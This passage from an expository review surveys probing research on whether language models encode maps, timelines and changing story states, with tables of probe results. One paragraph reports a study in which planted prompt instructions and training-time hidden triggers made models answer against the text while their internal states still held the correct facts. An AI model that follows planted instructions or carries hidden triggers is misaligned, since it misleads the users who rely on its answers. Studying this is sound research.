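Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six datasets of names, each with a location or a date. The world list contains cities, lakes, buildings and other places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. The list of historical figures covers 1000 BC to AD 2000. The table gives R² for probes on the smallest and largest Llama-2 models, measured on names not used to train the probes.

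| Dataset | Names | What the probe predicts | R², 7 billion parameters | R², 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | latitude and longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| United States places | 29,997 | latitude and longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | latitude and longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
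| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

To get these scores, they ran each name through the model and saved the activation at its last token. They then fitted the probe by ridge regression, which chooses the weights $W$ that minimise

$$\|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

Each row of $A$ is the activation for one name, and the corresponding row of $Y$ holds its true coordinates or date. The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights with strength $\lambda$, which makes it harder for a probe with thousands of weights to memorise its training names.

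The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes scored only slightly higher than linear ones, at 0.926 compared with 0.911 for world places in the largest model. Scores were by far the lowest for New York City, as Gurnee and Tegmark had expected, because that list consists largely of obscure schools, churches and housing projects. They also tried putting various prompts before the names. A prompt asking for the latitude and longitude made little difference, but ten random tokens lowered the scores considerably.

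### Country labels that can pass for a map

A probe could still score this high if the model records only which country a place is in, as Gurnee and Tegmark warned. Suppose one feature in the activations is 1 for places in France and 0 elsewhere, and another does the same for Norway. A latitude probe could give the first a weight of 46 and the second a weight of 61. It would then predict 46 degrees for both Lille and Marseille, and 61 degrees for everywhere in Norway. These predictions would be roughly right, but the information that Norway is further north than France would come only from the probe's training data.

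Such a probe has no weight for a country missing from its training data, so they left out one country at a time and tested the probe on places there. They scored each prediction by proximity error, the share of all places whose predicted locations are closer to the tested place's true location than its own predicted location is. Zero is perfect, and random guessing gives 0.5.

For the largest model, the average proximity error rose from 0.071 when the country was in the training data to 0.164 when it was not. For New York boroughs it rose from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to chance. The error for dates rose much less, from 0.115 to 0.119, when a whole century of historical figures was left out.

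The probes usually put a country missing from their training data in the right direction from the centre of the data, but not at the right distance. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe must learn to convert into degrees. They noted that overlapping features at several scales could produce the same result. For example, a feature for Scandinavia would help a probe trained without Norway to put it near Sweden. Features for longer periods, such as the Middle Ages, could similarly explain why leaving out a century has only a small effect.

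In another test, they left one type of entity, such as natural landmarks, out of the probe's training data instead of one region. The probe still located entities of that type fairly well, with an average error of 0.147, compared with 0.113 when the type was included. The directions that encode the locations of cities are therefore largely the same as those for lakes.

### Space neurons and time neurons

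Gurnee and Tegmark looked for evidence that the model uses the coordinates by searching for individual neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. They found some whose activity follows location or date across every type of name in a dataset, and called them space neurons and time neurons. No one trained these neurons to predict coordinates, so they cannot be an artefact of the probe's training.

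They then held one time neuron in the smallest model at a range of fixed values. They gave the model a famous song, film and book, each in a sentence that ended "was written in 19". In all three cases, changing the neuron's value could change the decade the model predicted.

They also switched off two space neurons and two time neurons, one at a time, while the model read Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten points in the text where the loss rose most for each neuron. For one space neuron, these were mostly in sentences about climate. The largest rise, about 2.1, came just before a code for a type of tropical climate, and it means the probability of the right token fell to about an eighth of what it had been. For the other space neuron, the next word was often "Europe".

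Gurnee and Tegmark call the existence of these neurons very strong evidence that the model uses spatial and temporal features, but the interventions support a narrower claim. A list of the ten worst cases does not show how much a neuron matters on average, and a feature that marks the tropics or Europe would help with those sentences whether or not the model has coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark did not try the counterpart of flipping a disc in Othello-GPT, which would be to change a city's encoded position and check whether the model's statements about its neighbours or climate changed to match.

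### Geography from word counts

The linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". The idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts is now called the distributional hypothesis. Static word embeddings are based on this idea. A program records which words occur within a few words of each other in a large collection of text, then compresses the record into vectors of typically 300 numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Each word has only one vector, so "Washington" has the same vector whether a sentence is about the city, the state or the president.

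These vectors could contain geographic information because nearby places share a climate, a language and institutions, and writers often mention them together. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested this with 50 large American cities. They took samples of articles from three newspapers and used latent semantic analysis, an early method that builds word vectors from counts of how often each word occurs in each paragraph. They measured the similarity between each pair of city vectors and had a program arrange the cities on a plane so that those with similar vectors lay close together.

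The arrangement loosely resembled the map of the United States. Its correlation with the true positions, across both dimensions, was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. When Louwerse and Zwaan asked 28 students in Memphis to mark the same cities on an almost blank sheet, the students' average map had a correlation of 0.56.

Newspaper stories often open with a city's name followed by its state, so two cities in Tennessee might look similar only because "Tennessee" follows both. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the analysis on a much larger and more varied collection of texts, counting only how often two city names occurred within five words of each other, and found a correlation of 0.32.

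Their method cannot tell north from south because it uses only similarities between cities, and turning a map upside down doesn't change the distances on it. Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, avoided this problem by comparing the vectors of 25 European capitals with the vectors for the compass points. They defined a city's "linguistic latitude" as its similarity to "north" minus its similarity to "south", and calculated its "linguistic longitude" in the same way from "east" and "west". In eight languages, capitals further north tended to have higher linguistic latitudes. The relationship was modest, and true position accounted for about 24% of the variance in linguistic latitude and 10% in linguistic longitude.

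These results leave a large gap between word counts and Llama-2, but they come from a few dozen cities and use no trained probe. A fair comparison needs the same names and the same kind of probe for both.

### The same probes on static vectors

Barenholtz made this comparison on two of the six datasets, world places and historical figures. He replaced the activations with static word embeddings and otherwise kept the original method, including the split between training and test names. He used three standard sets of embeddings, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, and represented each multi-word name by the average of its words' vectors.

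The averaged vectors gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. When Barenholtz ran Llama-2-7B, the smallest Llama-2 model, on the same names, it reached about 0.88 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death. Word associations therefore account for a large part of the score that Gurnee and Tegmark reported, but the language model clearly does better.

Barenholtz also looked for the words that carry the signal. Names of places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of places further west are closer to the names of American universities. Names of places further south are closer to "dengue" and "Madagascar". Each of these words is only a weak clue to a place's coordinates, but a probe can combine many of them.

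Some of Llama-2's lead might come from working out which place a name refers to. Averaged word vectors cannot do this, because they mix everything that the words in a name can mean. Barenholtz therefore tried a third kind of vector, from Wikipedia2Vec, a method that gives each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector. The method learns the vector from the words around links to the article and from the articles connected to it by links. The vector for a city's article thus reflects the words and articles associated with that city, rather than with anything else that shares its name.

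The next table compares these vectors with two language models, Llama-2-7B and the smaller Pythia-2.8B, on the names that have an article vector. In cells with two numbers, the first is for latitude and the second for longitude. The "order" columns are explained below.

| Representation | Places: R² | Places: median error | Places: order within countries | Deaths: R² | Deaths: median error | Deaths: order within centuries |
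|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 | 175 years | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.65 | 150 years | 0.07 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 | 109 years | 0.14 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.74 | 124 years | 0.10 |
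| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 | 84 years | 0.12 |

The article vectors predict year of death about as well as Llama-2-7B does, although nothing in them depends on reading a name in context. On places, they match Pythia's R² and fall 0.11 short of Llama-2's, but their median error is 2,448 km, compared with 758 km for Llama-2. Pythia's median error is only half that of the article vectors, despite the similar R². R² depends on squared errors, so a few very large errors can offset greater precision elsewhere.

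The comparison also gives the article vectors an advantage, as Barenholtz acknowledges. He supplied the identity of each place or person, which a language model has to infer from the name, and both the vectors and the datasets come from Wikipedia. He describes the result as an existence proof. It shows that fixed associations are enough for most of the probe's success once the right entity is known, but it doesn't show that a language model works this way.

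### Order within countries and centuries

Barenholtz next asked what the language models' extra accuracy consists of. He calculated the score from predicting each place's location as the average position of the training places in its true country. This baseline reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any Llama-2 model. Perfect country labels would therefore be more than enough to produce the published scores, even with no information about positions within a country.

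A map should also show where places lie within a country. To test this, he subtracted each country's average from both the true and the predicted coordinates and correlated what remained. The table's "order" columns give these correlations, where 1 would be a perfect match and country labels alone would score 0. Llama-2-7B reached 0.36 for latitude and 0.24 for longitude, well above the averaged word vectors but still low. For historical figures, no representation exceeded 0.14 within centuries.

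Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage lies mostly in sorting names into the right country or century, which richer word associations would also improve. For dates, this understates what the models do. The historical figures span nearly 2,800 years, so a representation that places people in roughly the right century is already a coarse timeline. Guessing the midpoint of the correct century would never be off by more than about 50 years, but the probe's median error is 84 years, so it can't be reading an accurate century label from Llama-2.

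For places, one of Barenholtz's further tests suggests that the activations contain more detail than the table shows. He removed everything from Llama-2's activations that a linear model could predict from the country, and trained a new probe on the rest. Its R² was close to zero, as expected, but it ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. The original probe probably made little use of this information because differences within countries contribute little to the total error. When he also removed what static word vectors could predict beyond the country, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Some of the order within countries therefore overlaps with word associations, but most of it remains and could still come from associations that averaged word vectors are too crude to capture.

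### Whole continents left out

In his most demanding test, Barenholtz left out a whole continent at a time, and every representation failed. The R² for Llama-2-7B fell from 0.89 to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than always guessing the average. The averaged word vectors did even worse. With the Americas left out, the probe on Llama-2 had a median error of about 152 degrees of longitude.

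This is compatible with the single-country test, in which the probes clearly beat chance, because the two tests measure different things. When only Norway is missing, the probe can still learn from Sweden, Finland and Denmark. When the Americas are missing, almost no training places lie between 30 and 130 degrees west, so the probe has to extrapolate its rule to that part of the globe.

The two scores are also sensitive to different mistakes. If a probe puts every place in Chile 1,000 km too far east, R² reflects the full 1,000 km, while proximity error counts only the other places that the probe has put nearer to the true location, which may be few. Gurnee and Tegmark found that held-out countries tended to be placed in the right direction but at the wrong distance, so R² would have made their results look worse too. Model size does not explain the difference, because in their test the 7-billion-parameter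 model did almost as well as the largest one.

Barenholtz ran a similar test on dates, with the historical figures divided into five periods. Here the language models did better than the static vectors. On periods left out of the probe's training, Llama-2-7B had an R² of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while the article vectors had −0.27. The article vectors had matched Llama-2 when the probe could train on every period, so this suggests that the two arrange dates differently, although 0.19 is a low score.

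Barenholtz argues that decoding accuracy alone cannot show that language models have an internal model of the world, though he does not claim that they lack one. He recommends that researchers report static embeddings alongside every probe result. He notes that the largest model he tested has 7 billion parameters, and that larger ones may encode finer detail or perform better with missing continents. He also notes that his comparisons involve no interventions, so they do not challenge the experiments on space and time neurons.

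### Why word counts contain circles and maps

Barenholtz shows that word associations contain coordinates, but not why they should take a form that a linear probe can read. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer a mathematical explanation. It begins with a score for how often two words occur near each other compared with chance:

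$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ occur together, and $P_iP_j$ is how often they would if they were unrelated. The score is 0 for unrelated words and positive for words that occur together more often than that. Karkada and colleagues build on an earlier result that common word-embedding methods approximately solve for vectors whose inner products equal these scores. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

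The four seasons make a simple example, with invented numbers. Suppose each season has a score of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the seasons before and after it, and 0.2 with the opposite season. These scores mean that the words occur together about 3, 1.7 and 1.2 times as often as chance would predict. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the table of scores is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

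Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, because a score depends only on how far apart two seasons are. Karkada and colleagues call this property translation symmetry.

To find vectors with these inner products, one looks for the matrix's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that keeps its proportions when the matrix multiplies it, and the factor by which it grows or shrinks is its eigenvalue. Take the list (1, 0, −1, 0), which separates winter from summer. The first row of the matrix gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, the second gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the other two give −0.8 and 0. The result is 0.8 times the original list, so the eigenvalue is 0.8. For any table with this symmetry the eigenvectors are waves, and here a wave that repeats $k$ times a year has the eigenvalue

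$$\lambda_k = 1 + 2(0.5)\cos\frac{\pi k}{2} + 0.2\cos \pi k$$

This gives 2.2 for the constant list (1, 1, 1, 1), 0.8 for a wave that repeats once a year, and 0.2 for the alternating list (1, −1, 1, −1). The value 0.8 occurs twice because a yearly wave can peak in winter, as in (1, 0, −1, 0), or in spring, as in (0, 1, 0, −1). Moving every season forward by one turns the first wave into the second and leaves the table of scores unchanged, so both waves have the same value.

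Each eigenvector, scaled to length 1 and multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, supplies one coordinate of the word vectors:

| Season | Constant (2.2) | Winter–summer (0.8) | Spring–autumn (0.8) | Alternating (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Spring | 0.74 | 0 | 0.63 | −0.22 |
| Summer | 0.74 | −0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Autumn | 0.74 | 0 | −0.63 | −0.22 |

The inner product of winter and spring is 0.55 + 0 + 0 − 0.05 = 0.5, as it should be. The first coordinate doesn't distinguish the seasons, because it is the same for all four. The middle two coordinates, which matter most after the first, place the seasons on a circle in calendar order. The calculation used no information about this cycle beyond what was in the scores.

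The order arises because the scores fall with distance. If opposite seasons had a score of 0.5 and neighbouring ones 0.2, the alternating list would have an eigenvalue of 1.1 and the yearly waves only 0.5. The strongest difference between the vectors would then separate winter and summer from spring and autumn.

Karkada and colleagues found the same pattern in real text. In English Wikipedia, the score for two months depends mainly on how many months apart they are, and falls roughly exponentially with that distance. The months form a circle both in word embeddings made from these counts and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. In the word embeddings, "May" is out of place because it is also a verb. It is also out of place in Gemma when the month appears alone, but after the words "The month of the year is" the distortion fades from layer to layer. A static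 embedding cannot make this correction because it has only one vector for both meanings.

### From seasons to years and maps

Years run in a line rather than a cycle, so the waves have to fit between two ends, like waves on a string. The slowest wave rises through most of the period. The next slowest is high in the middle and low towards both ends. Together they arrange the years along a horseshoe-shaped curve, and faster waves add ripples to it. Karkada and colleagues found such curves in word embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020. The curves have kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about these wars that the scores for those years depend on more than the distance between years.

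This explains why a linear probe works. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, so the probe can estimate the year even though the year is not one of the coordinates. Each added wave improves the approximation. For evenly spaced words, Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/r$ on a timeline and $1/\sqrt{r}$ on a map, where $r$ is the number of coordinates the probe uses.

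It also suggests a reason for the failures on missing continents, although Karkada and colleagues did not study them. Suppose that dates lie in perfect order along a half circle, with their position given by an angle $\theta$ from 0 to 180 degrees. A linear probe sees only $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. If it trains on dates at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, it can fit all three exactly with

$$\hat\theta = 45 - 45\cos\theta + 45\sin\theta$$

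At 135 degrees, however, this gives 109, and at 180 degrees it gives 90. The probe fails on the missing half even though every date is in its proper place on the curve. A probe's failure on a missing continent is therefore good evidence that the model has no flat map from which latitude and longitude can be read with one rule for the whole globe, but weaker evidence that the model has no orderly arrangement of places at all.

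Karkada and colleagues compared representations of the 48 contiguous US states with a theoretical model in which the score for two states depends only on the distance between their centres. Because the states are unevenly spaced, the researchers calculated the model's eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors vary gradually across the country, for example from coast to coast, and similar patterns appear in the word embeddings and in Gemma. The match is qualitative. The researchers chose the theoretical model's two settings by eye and left out Gemma's strongest pattern because it separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

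The theory shows that counts of word pairs are enough to explain the shape of Gemma's circles and maps. But the matching shape does not prove that Gemma gets them from those counts, because a network that represented the time of year for some other reason would presumably also put the months in a circle. Circles also appear in networks trained on arithmetic, where researchers have been able to examine how the network uses them.

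### A hidden variable behind the counts

Karkada and colleagues then removed the scores on which the circle seemed to depend. They set the score between every pair of months to zero in the table for 25,000 common words, as if the months were unrelated, and computed new embeddings of 1,000 numbers each. The months still formed a circle in the right order, with "May" again left out of the calculation.

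The information had survived in other words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues describe this with a hidden variable, the time of year $t$. Each seasonal word $i$ has a favourite time $t_i$, and its probability rises and falls around it:

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,[1 + g(t - t_i)]$$

The function $g$ is highest at zero and averages out to zero over the year. If two words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives

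$$P(i,j) = P(i)\,P(j)\,[1 + K(t_i - t_j)]$$

where $K$ depends only on the time between the two favourite seasons. This is the translation symmetry that the seasons example took for granted. It now follows from the fact that the same calendar influences many words at once. The months themselves account for only 144 of the 625 million scores in the table, so deleting those hardly disturbs the pattern. As a check, Karkada and colleagues kept only the months and ten seasonal words, and the circle returned. With the number words "one" to "seventeen" in place of the seasonal ones, the months came out in no clear order.

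Both sides of the wider dispute can use this result. A sceptic can say that the circle of months, and perhaps the map of the United States, requires only counts of which words occur near each other, so finding such a shape inside a language model would be no evidence of a world model. The other side can reply that the counts have this shape only because the seasons follow one another and places lie at particular distances. On this reading, a method that compresses the counts recovers a fact about the world that no single sentence states, much as Sutskever's argument about compression would predict. The hidden variable need not be real geography. Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020), in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, note that earlier researchers had recovered maps from novels as well as from news, including one of Middle-earth from *The Lord of the Rings*.

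The two readings agree about the counts and the vectors but differ over whether to call the result a model of the world. In the sense used so far, a world model must also have rules for updating the state, and these datasets cannot test for such rules. Paris has the same latitude throughout a text, so a vector that never changes is enough to store it. Gurnee and Tegmark accept that their maps and timelines are not a dynamic causal model, but regard them as ingredients of one. Barenholtz proposes testing language models on texts that give an item a different location or date from the one its name suggests. If a story begins by moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a fixed vector for the tower will still encode Paris as its location, and a model can place it in Rome only by updating that location from the story.

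## Stories and programs: following a situation that the text describes

The contents of a box can differ from story to story and change within a story, so a network cannot store them with the word "box" the way it can store a city's latitude with the city's name.

An invented text reads, "Box C is empty. Box B holds a key. Box A holds a coin. Ann moves whatever is in A to C, then whatever is in B to A, then whatever is in C to B, then whatever is in A to C. What is in box C?"

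| After | Box A | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
| the opening | coin | key | empty |
| A to C | empty | key | coin |
| B to A | key | empty | coin |
| C to B | key | coin | empty |
| A to C | empty | coin | key |

The answer is the key, but the word "key" occurs only once, next to box B. The order of the moves also matters, because box C ends up empty if Ann makes the first two in the opposite order.

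A reader can answer by tracking the contents of all three boxes and updating them after each move, which requires a world model in the sense used so far. A reader can also wait for the question and work backwards. Box C was last filled from A, A had been filled from B, and B held the key at the start. A reader who works backwards never finds out where the coin is. Both methods give the right answer, so researchers have to look inside a network to find out which one it uses.

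### Beakers and text adventures

A year before the Othello study, Li, Nye and Andreas looked for changing states inside BART and T5, two transformers that learn from ordinary text by restoring missing pieces (*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, 2021). They trained the networks further on two kinds of text. Alchemy texts list the contents of several beakers, then give human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix them. TextWorld texts come from a text adventure in which a player explores rooms and handles objects. The networks learned to continue these texts without ever seeing a record of the true state.

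A linear probe then predicted which statements, such as "the second beaker has 2 green", were true at the end of the text. For Alchemy, its input was the activations at the words that first described the beaker. Those activations can reflect later events because the encoders in BART and T5, unlike GPT-type models, let each position draw on later words as well as earlier ones.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which the probe, or a simple guess, got everything right about one beaker or object, or about the whole situation.

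| Method | One beaker | All beakers | One TextWorld object or pair | Whole TextWorld situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on trained T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Guess that nothing has changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The trained network clearly does better than the baselines, but on single beakers it beats guessing that nothing has changed by only 13 points, and the probe gets all the beakers right in only one text in seven.

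Li, Nye and Andreas also edited the activations. They took two texts with the same opening. In one, the first beaker is then drained, and in the other, the second is. They replaced the first text's activations for the description of the second beaker with those from the other text. The edited activations represented a situation that neither text described, in which both beakers were empty. Of the instructions T5 then produced, 75.4% were possible in that situation, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unedited texts.

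The network therefore uses the information it stores at a beaker's description. But draining is the simplest possible change, and a mark meaning "emptied" would explain the result without any tracking of amounts or colours. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tested language models through their predictions instead of probes and concluded that the models either do not capture the state or do not use it.

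### Programs that steer a robot

BART and T5 had already been trained on a great deal of ordinary text before these experiments. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, instead trained a transformer from scratch on programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. The robot can move forward, turn left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. Each training text shows five grids before and after a program runs, followed by the program, but never shows the grids between steps. The 500,000 training programs have six to ten operations each.

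Given new pairs of grids, the trained network wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time, although nobody had told it that the grids were a program's inputs and outputs. This result is relevant to Bender and Koller's claim that a developer would have to equip a learner to interpret unit tests. But every training text had the same layout and a correct program, so the network had a much easier task than a learner would have with public code.

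While the network wrote each program, probes read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. The combined score was 63.2% for a linear probe and 82.3% for the largest non-linear one. In the second half of training, these scores rose with the share of correct programs.

The non-linear probe might have found only a list of operations in the activations and learned to run the program itself. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the operations mean. Their "flip" rules swap left and right turns. Under their "adversarial" rules, "turn right" moves the robot forward, and every other operation turns it. They worked out where the robot would have gone under each set of rules and trained new probes to read that from the original activations. If the activations contained only a list of operations, the new probes should do about as well as the old ones.

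| Probe | Real rules | Flip rules | Adversarial rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The scores fell in every case, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the network represents more than a list of operations. In the control, the two-layer probe still scored 76.1% on a path the robot never took, which shows how much a strong probe can do by itself.

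The size of the drop is hard to interpret. Under the real rules, putting down or picking up a marker does not affect the robot's position or direction. Under the adversarial rules, these operations turn the robot, so the probe has more changes to predict, and its score could fall for that reason alone. The flip rules avoid this problem, but without obstacles the flipped path is a mirror image of the real one, so a probe could derive it from an encoding of the real path. The drops of 1.7 to 5.9 points under the flip rules are the safer evidence, although they may understate what the network encodes.

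A follow-up paper, *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024), generalizes the question. A researcher writes down a causal model of how the training text came about, then tests whether the network represents the causal model's hidden variables. In the Karel experiment, the hidden variables are the grids between the first and the last.

### Combining moves before applying them

These experiments do not show how a network computes the state. As in Othello, applying one move per layer would take too many layers. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found that transformers can learn a faster method. They trained language models to output the order of three or five objects after each of 100 rearrangements. The experiment shows how a transformer can track state when the task requires it. It does not show that next-token prediction on ordinary text leads to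 state tracking, because the training supplied the correct state after every step.

Suppose three cups stand in the order ABC. Someone swaps the first two, then the last two, then the first two, then the last two. Applying the swaps in turn gives BAC, BCA, CBA and CAB. But the swaps can also be combined before any of them is applied:

$$a_1a_2a_3a_4 = (a_1a_2)(a_3a_4)$$

The first pair of swaps sends the first cup to the end, and so does the second pair. A network can work out both effects at the same time. Sending the first cup to the end twice turns ABC into CAB, which is the right answer. If each round doubles the number of moves combined, seven rounds are enough for 100 moves. The intermediate results are rules for turning an earlier order into a later one, not states.

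To check for this method, Li, Guo and Andreas ran a network on two sequences that differed only in the first move. They copied the activations for the beginning of one sequence into the run on the other, and checked whether the answer changed to match. The length of the stretch they had to copy grew roughly exponentially with the depth of the layer, as repeated doubling predicts. The length of the sequences for which probes could recover the final order also grew exponentially with depth.

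Some of the networks combined this method with a shortcut. Any order of three cups can be reached by an even number of swaps or an odd number, but not both. After four swaps, for example, only ABC, BCA and CAB are possible. These networks computed in their early layers whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which ruled out half the orders, and found the rest of the answer by combining moves. Which method a network learned depended on its architecture and starting parameters, and sometimes only on the order of the training examples.

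Both kinds of network were almost perfect up to about the length of their training sequences, and then their accuracy dropped steeply. The networks with the shortcut generally did worse on longer sequences, and they still correctly identified whether the total was even or odd at lengths where they no longer got the order right. A lack of layers probably does not explain the drop, because the main network in these experiments has 12 layers, and 12 rounds of doubling would cover 4,096 moves. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether language models use either method for situations described in ordinary language.

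### Looking up the answer after the question

In ordinary stories, the evidence suggests that models use something closer to the backward method. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on short stories about two characters. In a typical story, Bob fills one opaque container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if the character could not know.

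The model gives each character, container and drink an internal code for whether it came first or second in the story. At the word "coffee", it stores the codes for Carla and her container alongside the code for the second drink. When the question is about Carla and her container, attention matches their codes with the stored ones and retrieves the code for the second drink. Another step uses that code to fetch the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these steps a lookback.

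They tested this account by copying activations between stories. In a second story, Carla comes first and her drink is tea, so the correct answer to the same question is "tea". They copied the activation at the last position from this story into the run on the original one. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea". Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The activation copied from these layers must have contained "first drink" rather than the word "tea", and the first drink in the original story is beer. A record of which words tend to occur together would not predict the change to "beer".

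Some stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions, so he knows what her container holds. The model handles this with a third lookback. The experimenters could change the model's answer about Bob from "unknown" to the drink by replacing only the activations for the sentence about who can see whom, if they did so in layers 10 to 23. After layer 31, replacing only the activations for the question and answer had the same effect. Between layers 23 and 31, they had to replace both, which suggests that the model connects the two in those layers. Prakash and colleagues are less sure what information this step retrieves.

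Each test used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, so the results do not explain its mistakes. The containers also never change once someone has filled them, so the model has to retain who did what but does not have to update anything.

### Objects that come and go

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added state changes in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*. Their texts list the contents of seven boxes, then describe objects being added, removed or moved between boxes, and end with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". They applied linear probes to CodeLlama-13B's activation at that last word. Probes that predicted whether an object was in the box named in the phrase were right almost 90% of the time, where chance is about 50%. The accuracy of probes that predicted which box each mentioned object was in stayed below 30%, where chance is about 12%.

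The model therefore appears to work out the contents of one box once that box becomes relevant, without keeping a record of all seven. Tang and colleagues also found no sign that it applies the changes one after another, either while reading the text or from layer to layer at the end. It seems to collect the relevant mentions all at once. This can work because these texts name the object involved in every change. It would not work for the text about Ann, which describes her moves without naming the coin or the key.

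The model uses a shortcut to keep track of removed objects. When a text includes "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model marks the jar as removed but does not link the mark to Box 2. Erasing the mark at the word "jar" made the model list the jar again, while the same edit at the box number had no effect. In the standard test, each object is in only one place, so treating it as gone from every box gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues predicted that the model would fail where this is not true, and wrote 300 texts for each of three such cases. The table shows how often the models wrongly treated the object as gone.

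| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in box 3. Remove the hat from box 0. What is in box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| There is a pill in box 0 and another in box 3. Remove the pill from box 0. What is in box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from box 1. Put the peach in box 0. What is in box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The first case is the least informative, because the instruction makes no sense as written and a reader might assume that the writer meant box 3. The other two cases have clear answers. The larger model almost never failed when an object was put back, but it still left out the second pill in about a quarter of the texts. Erasing the mark restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two cases, so the mark was probably the main cause. It restored the object in only 24% of CodeLlama's failures in the third case, where the model also has to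 get the order of the two changes right.

### Correct encodings behind wrong answers

A model can give a wrong answer even when it has represented the situation. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built probes that read whole statements from a model's activations. The probes should recover WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist) from "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." To do this, they have to detect the names and jobs and also match each job to the right person.

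Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences, but the probes also worked when the same information was rewritten as short stories or translated into Spanish. The researchers then examined three causes of model answers that contradict the text: instructions planted in the prompt, hidden triggers planted in training, and gender bias. In all three cases, the probes still recovered the information in the text. A model might therefore answer that a woman is a nurse when the text describes her as a physicist, even though the model's activations still contain the correct pairing.

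Feng and colleagues conclude that language models often encode a faithful world model but decode it unfaithfully. Their "world model" is a set of facts from the text, limited to a fixed list of properties, so it is weaker than an encoding with rules for updating. The result also supports the usual doubt about probes, because the model's answers in these cases did not follow the information that the probes could read.

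### A grid hidden in the prompt

In all these experiments, the models could learn from their training how the situation changes. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, instead gave Gemma-2-27B a structure that it could learn only from the prompt. They arranged 16 squares in a 4 by 4 grid and gave each square four related words, such as four animals or four foods. A random walk moved between neighbouring squares, and each step added one of the current square's words, chosen at random, to the prompt. The prompt was up to 2,048 tokens long and did not mention the grid.

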